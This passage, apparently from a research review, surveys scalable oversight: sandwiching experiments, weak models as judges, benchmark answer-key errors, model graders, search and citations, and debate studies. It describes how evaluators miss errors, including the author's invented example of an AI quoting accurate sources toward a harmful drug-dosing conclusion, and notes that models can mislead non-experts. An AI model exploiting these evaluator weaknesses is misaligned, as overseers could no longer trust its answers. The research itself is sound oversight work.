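*Confirmation bias* also reports a new experiment, with questions on topics participants would know little about. The researchers recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. They chose the questions so that the model, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four. The published version and the method section of the preprint identify the model as GPT-3.5, though the preprint says GPT-4 elsewhere. The researchers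 gave participants the questioning techniques that had seemed useful in the 2022 experiment, but did not let them use the internet.

Participants were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 71% afterwards. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done better by always accepting its usual answer.

Each of the 192 participants answered one question on which the model's usual answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right. In the other 576 cases, the usual answer was right, and participants got about 100 of them wrong. They therefore lost more correct answers by using their own judgement than they gained.

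Participants caught the model's error in only 40 of the 72 successes. In those 40, they noticed the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or did both. In another 20, the model supported the right option during the conversation, because it does not always give the same answer. The other 12 were accidents or cases in which the conversation had taught the participant nothing useful. Participants therefore caught the error in about one in five of all the cases in which the model's usual answer was wrong. *Confirmation bias* warns that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose false claims are consistent with each other, or one that deceives people competently.

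People who know little also find it hard to tell which answers they know. When participants said their first answer was more than a guess, they were right only 60% of the time. People lose accuracy on average if they reject the answer of a model that is right 75% of the time because of a hunch that is right 60% of the time.

Half of the participants also read two arguments that the model had written, one for each option, before they talked to it. These participants scored 73% overall, compared with 69% for the other half, a difference small enough that it could be chance, but they did clearly better on the questions where the model's usual answer was wrong. They were also more cautious. By the end of the conversation, they raised the odds they gave to the model's usual answer about threefold, while the others raised them about fivefold.

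One possible reason is that a person who doesn't know contract law also doesn't know what to ask about it, and the argument for the other option raises points she would not have thought of. But the researchers had not planned the comparison on the model's errors in advance, so it should be repeated. Participants also spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources, and either of these could have limited what they caught. The same team's second experiment allowed about 20 minutes of online research per question, and participants' accuracy still did not rise above the model's.

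### Which gap did the non-experts have?

These experiments measure whether a person does better with a model. They don't show whether the model made up for missing knowledge or limited reasoning, because non-experts usually have both problems. A contract lawyer knows rules that a layperson doesn't, and has also spent years applying several rules to one set of facts. If a layperson with a model does as well as the lawyer, the model may have supplied the rules or applied them for the layperson.

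The two arms of the 2022 experiment come closest to separating missing knowledge from limited reasoning, because participants mostly lacked knowledge in one and time in the other. But the arms also differed in subject and in whether participants could check what the model told them. In both arms, participants conversed freely with the model, which could supply facts, reasoning or the answer itself. A participant who asks for the definition of a negative covenant is filling a knowledge gap. If she pastes in the whole question and copies the reply, we can't tell from her score whether she lacked knowledge, reasoning ability or both.

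Experimenters could recruit non-experts who have only one of the gaps. To study missing knowledge, they might ask physicists to judge answers to legal questions with no time limit, since physicists are used to long arguments but don't know the law. To study limited reasoning, they might ask contract lawyers to judge answers about a long contract in five minutes. They could also run the four-condition test and have a model supply the facts and the step-by-step help.

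Even a well-designed sandwiching experiment works only while the model is worse than the experts. As models improve, researchers must find harder tasks, and fewer experts can check the answers.

### Weaker models as the non-experts

Experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up, and each participant may need ten minutes or more for a single question. Some researchers therefore replace the non-experts with a weaker language model, an approach they call artificial sandwiching. This lets them test a new method in hours.

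Anthropic uses this substitution to study whether its Claude model can discover better methods of supervision. A weak model stands in for humans, and a strong model for the much more capable systems humans might one day have to oversee. The researchers score each method by how much it closes the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could achieve.

Experimenters can create one gap at a time more easily when the evaluator is a weaker model than when it is a person. They can't remove a lawyer's knowledge of the law, but they can test the same model with and without a reference text, or with and without room to reason step by step. They can also limit how much text the model can process at once, so that it must rely on a stronger model to read a long story. Choosing a smaller model does not separate the gaps, because smaller models tend to know fewer facts and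 reason less well. A score like Anthropic's therefore reflects both gaps, as the accuracy of human non-experts does.

Weaker models may also be poor substitutes for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that human judges corrected their mistakes through debate, but weaker AI models did not. If that holds more widely, a method that fails with a model as the judge might still work with people.

Another problem is that two models from the same developer may have no conflict of interest. If the stronger model is trying to give the right answer, the weaker one will do best by accepting whatever it says, and the experiment will not test oversight. The experimenter has to make the stronger model misleading some of the time, for example by instructing it to defend a wrong answer. Debate does this automatically when exactly one of the two answers is correct, since one debater must defend the wrong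 one.

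## What can expert evaluators supply, and what can they not?

Sandwiching experiments use non-experts as judges. Where experts are available, the direct remedy for a knowledge gap is to let them judge instead. A pharmacist would probably have immediately rejected the plan that combined meropenem with valproate. But experts are scarce and expensive, so it helps to know how much they add to what a capable outsider could look up.

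### What outsiders could not look up in half an hour

The best-known measurement comes from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. "GP" stands for "Google-proof". People who had a doctorate or were working towards one wrote questions in their own field. A second expert in the field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third expert answered the new version. Three people with similar training in other fields then tried the revised question. They could use any website but no AI assistants, and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

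The experts got 65% of the questions right, or 74% if we leave out clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. The outsiders got 34%. Every question has four options, so guessing would yield about 25%. We would expect somebody who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest to score 34%, and somebody who knows 53% and guesses the rest to score 65%.

The outsiders were used to difficult technical material, so poor general reasoning is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Most of the facts they needed were probably on the web. But a physicist with a chemistry question may not know which fact matters, and she may not be able to understand the right page in half an hour even if she finds it. Some of the experts' lead may also come from having solved many similar problems before.

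The gap between experts and outsiders is probably smaller on ordinary questions, because Rein and colleagues paid GPQA's writers more for questions that experts could answer and outsiders could not. Half an hour is also short compared with the days someone might spend checking an important decision.

GPQA is no longer hard for AI systems. The best GPT-4 set-up that Rein and colleagues tested in 2023 scored 39%. In November 2025, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts agreed on and most outsiders got wrong. Developers have released stronger models since. The human results are still useful because they measure what people can find out by searching.

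### How often experts disagree

GPQA's experts disagreed with the official answer about a quarter of the time, even excluding their clear mistakes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), another exam written by experts, has had more serious trouble. It has 2,500 questions in many fields, chosen so that the leading models of the time would fail them. Expert reviewers did not have to check an explanation fully if that would take more than five minutes.

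In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Using one of its agents together with human experts, it found that published research contradicted about 29% of the official answers. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the audit covered 321 questions. The literature supported about half of the answers, and the verdict on the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation.

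One disputed question asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The official answer is one hour. FutureHouse read the relevant standard as applying the one-hour limit only to vials, so that the ampoule must be used immediately, and an outside expert agreed. Someone who knew of the one-hour rule, but not exactly what it covers, would accept the official answer.

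Choosing questions that models fail also concentrates errors, because a model that answers correctly will be marked wrong on any question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong official answers, and models get 80% of the sound ones right. The models fail 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones. Selection alone has raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

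Phan and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that, in their own review of the public questions, experts disagreed with the official answer in 15.4% of cases, and in about 18% of cases in biology, chemistry and health. They argue that such rates are normal for difficult expert material. They add that the 18% figure rises to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question.

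That explains much of the difference between the two estimates, but it doesn't show which is closer to the true error rate. A single dissenter may have found an error that her colleagues missed, or she may be wrong. Requiring several reviewers to object filters out individual mistakes, but also some correct objections that only one reviewer knew enough to make.

A later check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), took more time over each question. Experts examined all 2,500 questions, and language models attempted each one several times to show where they disagreed with the official answer. 668 questions passed unchanged. Experts repaired another 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689, in some cases because they still disagreed. The flaws ranged from wrong answers to missing conditions and bad notation, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers.

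Eight language models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam. We would expect this if the corrections are right, but Zhai and colleagues also used language models to find flaws and propose repairs, so the higher scores are not independent confirmation.

Some of these errors came from lack of time, since an expert with five minutes may know every fact she needs and still not finish checking. More time and more reviewers helped with those errors. The 689 unsettled questions are harder to deal with because nobody can say which expert to believe.

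### Using a model in place of the expert

Developers often use a language model as the judge because it is cheaper than an expert. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, compared the two in dietetics and mental health. They wrote 25 questions in each field and had two models answer them. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists then chose the better answer to each question in their field, and GPT-4 did the same for both fields. In a second experiment, ten lay people per field also chose the better answers. The table shows how often the evaluators agreed on which answer was better overall. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement.

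| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert helped only slightly. Its agreement rates are all multiples of four percentage points, which is consistent with each of the 25 questions counting once. In that case, the instruction changed the result on one question per field. GPT-4 matched lay people's choices better than it matched experts' choices. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, a judge trained that way inherits lay people's knowledge gaps.

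The explanations suggest what GPT-4 missed. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told somebody with a few vague symptoms what condition they probably had. GPT-4 often failed to flag such problems. It also tended to treat longer answers as clearer, while the experts worried that they would overwhelm a patient. The disagreement was therefore partly about what makes a good answer, and giving GPT-4 more facts would not have resolved that part of the disagreement.

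GPT-4 dates from 2023, and more recent models have done better on tasks where experts say in advance what to look for. For HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, doctors wrote criteria for judging answers to health questions, and GPT-4.1 graded whether each answer met them. In five of the seven areas OpenAI tested, GPT-4.1's grades matched the doctors' better than the average doctor's did. However, OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and the doctors had already done much of the evaluation by writing the criteria. The best model also did better than the clinician on the medical answers in FindTheFlaws.

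The rates from 2024 are a poor guide to how good model judges are now. Their agreement with experts is also limited by how often experts agree with each other. If two dietitians agree 75% of the time, a judge that agrees with a dietitian 75% of the time may be as good as another dietitian, and this measure couldn't show that a judge was better.

### Ruling out answers in one's own field

Sometimes no available expert knows the answer. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem is not the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements.

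Suppose every patient has one of four kinds of disease, and there is a specialist for each kind. For each patient, the developer picks one of the four specialists at random and asks whether the disease belongs to their field. If the specialist says yes, the developer knows which kind of disease the patient has, but a no rules out only one of the four.

Suppose an AI system is wrong about 300 of 1,000 patients for whom the specialist said no. For each of those 300, the specialist is equally likely to come from any of the three wrong fields, one of which the AI named, so the specialist will rule out the AI's answer about 100 times. A competent specialist never rules out a correct answer. The developer therefore sees about 100 rejections, multiplies by three, and estimates that the AI is wrong about 300 patients and right about 70%, though she may not know the correct diagnosis for any of them.

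In general, if there are *K* options and the AI's answer survives in a share *q* of the cases, its estimated accuracy is

(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

In the example, *K* is 4 and *q* is 0.9, so the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7.

However, each rejection carries little information. To match the precision of a given number of known answers, the developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many rejections, where *K* is the number of options and *A* is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.9 times as many for the AI above, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

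A developer can assess a single AI system with fewer consultations by taking each of its diagnoses to a specialist in the field it named. The specialist can settle whether the diagnosis is right, so 100 consultations are as informative as 100 cases with known answers. But those verdicts apply only to that system's answers. Labels from randomly chosen specialists can be reused for any number of systems, which makes them more useful for comparing hundreds of designs.

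Yin and colleagues tested their estimates on standard benchmarks with small OpenAI models. The next table shows the accuracy measured with all the known answers, alongside two estimates of it. One estimate uses only "not this one" labels, and the other combines these labels with 300 known answers (120 for GPQA).

| Benchmark | All known answers | "Not this one" labels only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
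| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 78.0% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 92.7% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA | 59.5% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics, answer only | 44.2% | 41.1% | 44.9% |
| Mathematics, with reasoning | 83.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The combined estimate is within one percentage point of the measured accuracy everywhere except on GPQA, where it was too high, as was the estimate from the 120 known answers alone (64.2%). The method did worse on 496 Japanese financial reports that a model had to sort into 16 industries. There, the rejections alone gave an estimate of 11% with a standard deviation of about 16 points, which is too uncertain to be useful.

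Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide two programs that automatically search for better ways to combine several calls to a model. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts. However, the researchers tried two versions of the signal and reported whichever did better.

No specialists took part in this work. The researchers generated the labels from the answer keys, so every "no" was correct. Their results confirm the arithmetic but don't show how well the method works with people. If specialists wrongly say "no" to one in ten of the cases in their field and make no other mistakes, then with four options the estimate for an AI that is right 70% of the time falls to 64%. For an AI that is right 95% of the time, it falls to 86%, so the AI seems to make almost three times as many errors as it does. As the AI gets more accurate, the specialists'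 mistakes account for a larger share of its apparent errors. Given how often experts disagreed about Humanity's Last Exam, an error rate of one in ten does not seem pessimistic.

### When the error lies between fields

The method also assumes that the right answer belongs to exactly one specialist. Yin and colleagues suggest using it for debugging, where engineers responsible for different parts of a product could each confirm that a fault does not come from their part. But in a delivery system, one component might send a parcel's weight in pounds while another reads it as kilograms, with each working as its own team intended. If the system has four components, all four engineers will correctly answer that the fault is not in their part. A developer who stops after three such answers will wrongly blame the fourth team.

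Here a colleague could fill each engineer's knowledge gap with one sentence, if either of them knew that the sentence mattered. To find that out, somebody has to compare the parts, and the number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten components make 45 pairs, and a fault that appears only when three components interact could be in any of 120 combinations. If the team wrote down everything its members know and gave it to one person, she would still have to keep ten specialists' knowledge in mind while she looked for the two facts that conflict.

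## Do search and cited evidence make up for missing knowledge?

An evaluator who has no expert to ask can search for the missing fact or require the AI system to cite evidence for its claims. Either costs much less than a specialist's time. But people from outside the field who attempted GPQA's questions had the whole web and more than half an hour for each question, and they did only a little better than guessing. An evaluator may not be able to use a fact even when it is online. Following one check from start to finish helps show why.

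### From a claim to a verdict

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. To check it, an evaluator splits the claim into its two parts, searches for sources on each, picks out the relevant passages, and decides whether they support that part. She then combines the results, since the claim is true only if both parts are.

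The claim about the moons is easy to check, because when Si and colleagues ran their experiments, Wikipedia listed 14, which is more than 13. The spacecraft claim is harder, because an article about Voyager 2 flying past Neptune in 1989 shows that one spacecraft went there but doesn't rule out others. The evaluator needs an explicit statement that Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft to have visited, or a complete list of missions.

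Finding and reading sources mostly takes knowledge. The evaluator has to know what to search for and which websites to trust, and she has to understand the passages she finds. Search can therefore supply a missing fact only to someone who already knows enough to find and understand it. Splitting up the sentence being checked, working out what a passage implies and combining the results mostly take reasoning.

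This kind of check also covers only what the answer states. Every sentence in the treatment plan that combined meropenem with valproate might be true. Sources would confirm that meropenem treats infections that resist other antibiotics and that valproate prevents seizures. The evaluator would have no reason to search for the two drugs together unless she already suspected a problem. She could routinely look up every pair of drugs, which means 15 searches for a patient on six drugs. A program can do that in seconds, so the routine can replace knowing which pairs are dangerous, although designing it requires knowing that drugs interact.

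### Answers that come with sources

Developers first trained language models to cite evidence partly to make the raters' work easier. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. The model could run searches, follow links and save passages, which raters then saw alongside the answer. Nakano and colleagues point out that judging an answer without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine. With references, a rater only has to compare the answer with a few passages. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answers to answers that people had written using the same browser.

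The drawback of cited evidence is that the model selects it, so a rater who doesn't search for herself will not come across a source that contradicts the answer.

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backs its answers with exact quotations. When the model quotes, the software restricts it to text that appears in the source, so it cannot invent a quotation. Experimenters have since used similar checks on quotations in debates. Raters judged whether each of GopherCite's answers was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true.

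GopherCite's answers, which included exact quotations, met both standards for 80% of factual questions and 67% of questions that asked for an explanation. When it declined to answer the third of the questions it was least sure about, the figures for the rest rose to 90% and 80%. These rates date from 2022, before AI search tools were in wide use, and are a poor guide to how often today's tools cite sources that support their answers. They do show that a quotation can be real without supporting the claim. If a tool gives only a link, the reader also has to find the relevant passage before checking it.

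An answer can also be false even when the quoted evidence supports it. GopherCite gave some answers like this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Menick and colleagues did not filter out unreliable websites, and the model sometimes picked misleading evidence from authoritative sources.

Later systems also automated the rater's job. Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in 2024. According to *HalluLens* (2025), it uses GPT-3.5 to split a long answer into individual facts and checks each one with Google searches. In preliminary experiments for *FactAlign* (2024), replacing Google with Wikipedia made little difference. The Wikipedia version's counts of supported and unsupported facts had correlations of 0.93 and 0.82 with SAFE's, though both checkers could be wrong where they agree.

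### Model judges that can search

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared how well a model judge and people could tell whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies to users were accurate. Their model, trained at Google DeepMind, splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim, and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the model's confidence.

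The model was right about 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The reference verdicts came from more careful human raters, so a few of the model's apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes.

On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall. The gain is small, but the method differs from the strategy that may explain the sandwiching results, in which people answer what they know and accept the model's answer to everything else. Here the model's own confidence identified sentences that people judged more accurately than the model did. However, Jain and colleagues chose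 the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

A follow-up suggests that the result does not carry over easily to other tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, transcripts of AI agents and cases of deception. Majority votes among three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of items, so always picking the right one when they disagreed would have scored 78%. The researchers tried 260 set-ups for choosing between them by confidence, but even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points worse than relying on the better of the two alone. They had picked tasks that models find hard,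 so the 65.3% does not describe model judges in general.

Shi and colleagues also tested assistants that could not search. In one method, a model showed people up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short justification. On FACTS, a set of factual questions, people were 26.3 points less accurate with this help than without it. That is a large gap, though the comparison was not designed to measure cause and effect. An assistant that lacks the facts can still write convincing justifications, and an evaluator who doesn't know the facts either may have no way to tell that the justifications are wrong.

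### Showing people the evidence or the conclusion

When a model has done the research, developers can show the evaluator the passages it found, the conclusion it drew, or both. Si and colleagues asked 80 people to judge 20 claims each. The claims came from a game in which players write statements about Wikipedia articles to fool each other, and checking any of them took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, an explanation that ChatGPT had written from those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and the explanation, or two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

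ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. The next table shows how often people were right when ChatGPT's single explanation reached the correct verdict and when it did not.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

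Over all the claims, people scored 73% with passages and 74% with the explanation, compared with 59% with neither. The explanation also cut the time per claim from about two and a half minutes to one. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than chance. Having the passages as well helped somewhat, but they still did worse than people who had only the passages. People given both spent about 2.7 minutes per claim. Users of an AI search tool, who aren't paid to check claims, probably spend less.

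In the table, people reading explanations are 8 points more accurate than people reading passages when the model is right and 19 points less accurate when it is wrong, so explanations would give higher overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. If people's rates stayed the same with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score about 84% with its explanations and 78% with passages. But they would catch only 35% of the model's errors with explanations, compared with 54% with passages, and developers need evaluators to catch errors. Both groups would also score lower than someone who always accepted the model's verdict, who would score 95%.

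Jain and colleagues found something similar with a more capable model. They gave people different parts of its output on the 280 sentences it was unsure about. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%, and no other form of help produced a reliable improvement. When people also saw the model's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the model judged correctly and worse on those it got wrong. With only the search results and quotations, they improved from 71.3% to 79.3% when the model's verdict was right and did about as well as before when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%).

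The advantage of showing only evidence did not last. By a later round, the same pool of people had practised, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the model's full output made them less accurate. One explanation is that the quotations had mostly saved people from needing to search well, which they had since learned to do. Shi and colleagues also found that on items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time alone but 20.6% of the time with its suggested answers.

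### Searches that mislead

The evaluator can also do the searching herself. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this in five experiments with Americans, who judged recent, popular news stories that professional fact-checkers had also rated. The table shows how much more often people rated a false or misleading story as true when asked to search online.

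| Comparison | When people judged the stories | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| People asked to search and people not asked | Within 48 hours of publication | 5.7 points |
| Same people before and after searching | Within 48 hours | 7.1 points |
| Same people before and after searching | Three to six months later | 6.6 points |
| Same people before and after searching, stories on COVID-19 | Within 72 hours | 6.7 points |
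| People required to search and people not asked | Within 72 hours | 10.7 points |

In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated a story as false changed their rating to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated a story as true changed their rating to false.

In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded people's searches and results. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false story than people who had not searched. Belief rose among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites. When people pasted the story's headline or web address into Google, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false story predicted an "engineered famine". Searches that included the word "engineered" returned unreliable sites 63% of the time, while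 searches that mentioned a famine without that word never did.

People who know little about a topic tend to search using the words of the claim they are checking. If the claim is false, these searches may return pages that repeat it, because those pages use the same words. But search results were not randomly assigned, so people who got poor results may have differed in other ways.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true stories. In the fifth experiment, belief in true stories rose by 15 points, more than belief in false ones, so searching made people slightly better at telling the two apart. In the second, belief in true stories rose by only about 2 points and belief in false ones by 7, so searching made people worse at this. By contrast, in *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, a study of 104 people, participants rated misleading videos as less credible after searching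 the internet.

*Confirmation bias* reports a similar effect with AI answers instead of news stories. In its second experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they gave their own estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4 that they knew was usually but not always correct, and then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half also received six questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its answer.

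After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for the wrong answers, so the research was of some use. The suggested questions did not help, as people who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

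Many participants treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support for the answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". How much this should count depends on how likely the evaluator was to find a mistake if there was one. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, and the evaluator never finds evidence against a correct answer. If she would find evidence against a wrong answer eight times out of ten, then finding none should raise her confidence from 75% to 94%. If she would find it one time in ten, her confidence should rise only to 77%. A surgeon who finds nothing wrong with an answer about surgery therefore learns much more than a layperson does, even if the layperson searches for just as long.

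### Accurate quotations and a wrong conclusion

Sometimes an evaluator has good sources and still gets the answer wrong. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue that the Neptune claim was false, it cited real proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had already visited. Not all such mistakes are this easy to catch.

Suppose the AI system that recommended meropenem now accounts for the interaction with valproate. It recommends meropenem again, with 2.6 times the normal dose of valproate, and quotes three sources. A laboratory report shows that meropenem kills the bacteria. The Boston study found that valproate levels fell by a median of 62% in patients taking it for seizures. In a third study, patients' valproate levels rose in proportion to the dose. (The laboratory report and the third study are invented.) If 38% of the normal level remains, about 2.6 times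 the normal dose (1/0.38) should restore it.

All three quotations are accurate and support the sentences they are attached to, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. The 62% fall is a median, so many patients' levels fall by more or less than that. On the higher dose, a patient whose level falls by 80% would still have only about half the normal level, and one whose level falls by 40% would have nearly 60% too much. Also, the patients in the third study were not taking meropenem, so their results are not evidence that a higher dose works for patients who are. In practice, raising the dose often fails to restore the level.

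An evaluator who checks each quotation against its source will approve this plan, because the mistake is in the step that combines the quotations, which has no quotation of its own. She can spot the first problem without medical training if she thinks about what a median is. To spot the second, she has to ask which patients each study describes.

She could also skip the inference and look up what happens when doctors raise the valproate dose during treatment with meropenem. That would turn a reasoning gap into a knowledge gap, which one good source could close. It works only if somebody has already tested the conclusion, so evaluators can rarely do it when an AI system proposes something new.

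### When evidence closes a knowledge gap

Evidence makes up for missing knowledge if the evaluator finds it, has good reason to trust it, and understands it, and if it is enough to settle the question. Search engines and models that cite sources mainly help with finding it. Si and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how much that helps. The ten paragraphs people were shown contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. Somebody who used that evidence perfectly and guessed on the other claims would have scored about 91%, but people scored 73%. Missing evidence therefore explains at most about 9 of the 27 points they lost, and they lost the other 18 despite having the evidence they needed.

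Si and colleagues looked at cases in which people had both the passages and a correct explanation but still reached the wrong verdict. The most common cause was misinterpreting the evidence, which accounted for 38% of these cases. In another 29%, there wasn't enough evidence and people had to guess. One person judged it true that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times, although they had found only a couple of tours in the passages and no mention of eleven.

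An evaluator who doesn't know a field often can't tell which of its websites are reliable, so she may not know whether to trust what she finds. Developers can help by restricting searches to sources that experts have vetted, as a hospital might do for drug information. Vetting takes some of the experts' time, but they need to vet each source only once, and evaluators can then use it for thousands of answers.

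When a pharmacist warns a doctor about meropenem and valproate, the doctor doesn't have to search, she has reason to trust the pharmacist, and the warning is in words she understands. If she asks whether a higher dose would solve the problem, the pharmacist can answer that too.

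## What do debate experiments test when the judge cannot read the source text?

An AI system that cites evidence chooses what to quote. Debate could correct this weakness, because an opponent who wants to win has a reason to quote any passage that contradicts the answer. Several experiments have tested the idea on QuALITY, a set of short stories and questions also used in the first sandwiching experiment. The results depend on how the researchers limited the judge. Debate did not help judges who could open the story but had little time to read it. Judges who could see only quoted passages were more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser who might be misleading them.

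### Judges with little time

In one of the stories, an alien ship is carrying people off, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A writer defending the correct answer quoted the ship begging a passenger not to hurt himself because its masters would be displeased. A writer defending the wrong answer quoted the same lines and argued that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters.

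These arguments come from an experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They hired 14 experienced writers to read the stories and argue for an assigned answer in up to 500 characters. Each argument came with one to three short quotations. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds with the story and could click on a quotation to see it in the text.

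The judges saw the story alone, the story with both writers' quotations, or the story with the quotations and the arguments. The next table shows how often they were right, grouped by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer to each question.

| Why the researchers picked the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
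| Careful readers had found it the most tempting | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Quotations raised accuracy for all three kinds of question. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly for each kind, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers who replied said they had ignored the arguments because they distrusted them. Most workers answered before the 90-second limit, and pilot tests with 60 or 120 seconds gave similar results, so it is unclear how much the time limit reduced their accuracy.

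The writers in this experiment never replied to each other, and replies might be what makes a debate useful. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added counter-arguments by a new group of writers (10 according to the main text, 12 according to the appendix). They chose the 16 best judges from a pilot group of 32, gave them up to five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain.

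These judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and quotations alone, 72.8% when they also saw the opening arguments, and 72.2% when they had read the counter-arguments too. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, since the researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and most of the counter-arguments addressed the other writer's points.

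### Judges who see only quotations

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge open the story. Their 19 participants, most of them from New York University's debate team, worked as both debaters and judges. On each turn, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. A consultant got twice as much space. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

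Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. On average, a debate lasted 2.7 rounds and revealed 3.5% of the story, while a consultancy lasted 4 rounds and revealed 5.8%. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the consultancies began about four months after the debates and the group of participants changed over time.

Michael and colleagues also scored each judge on the probability she gave to the correct answer. The score was the base-2 logarithm of that probability, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50:50 and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Judges of debates averaged −0.89 and judges of consultancies −1.24, so on average the consultancy judges would have scored better by ignoring the consultant and saying 50:50. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 points of their loss. Most of the rest came from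 judges who were confident and wrong.

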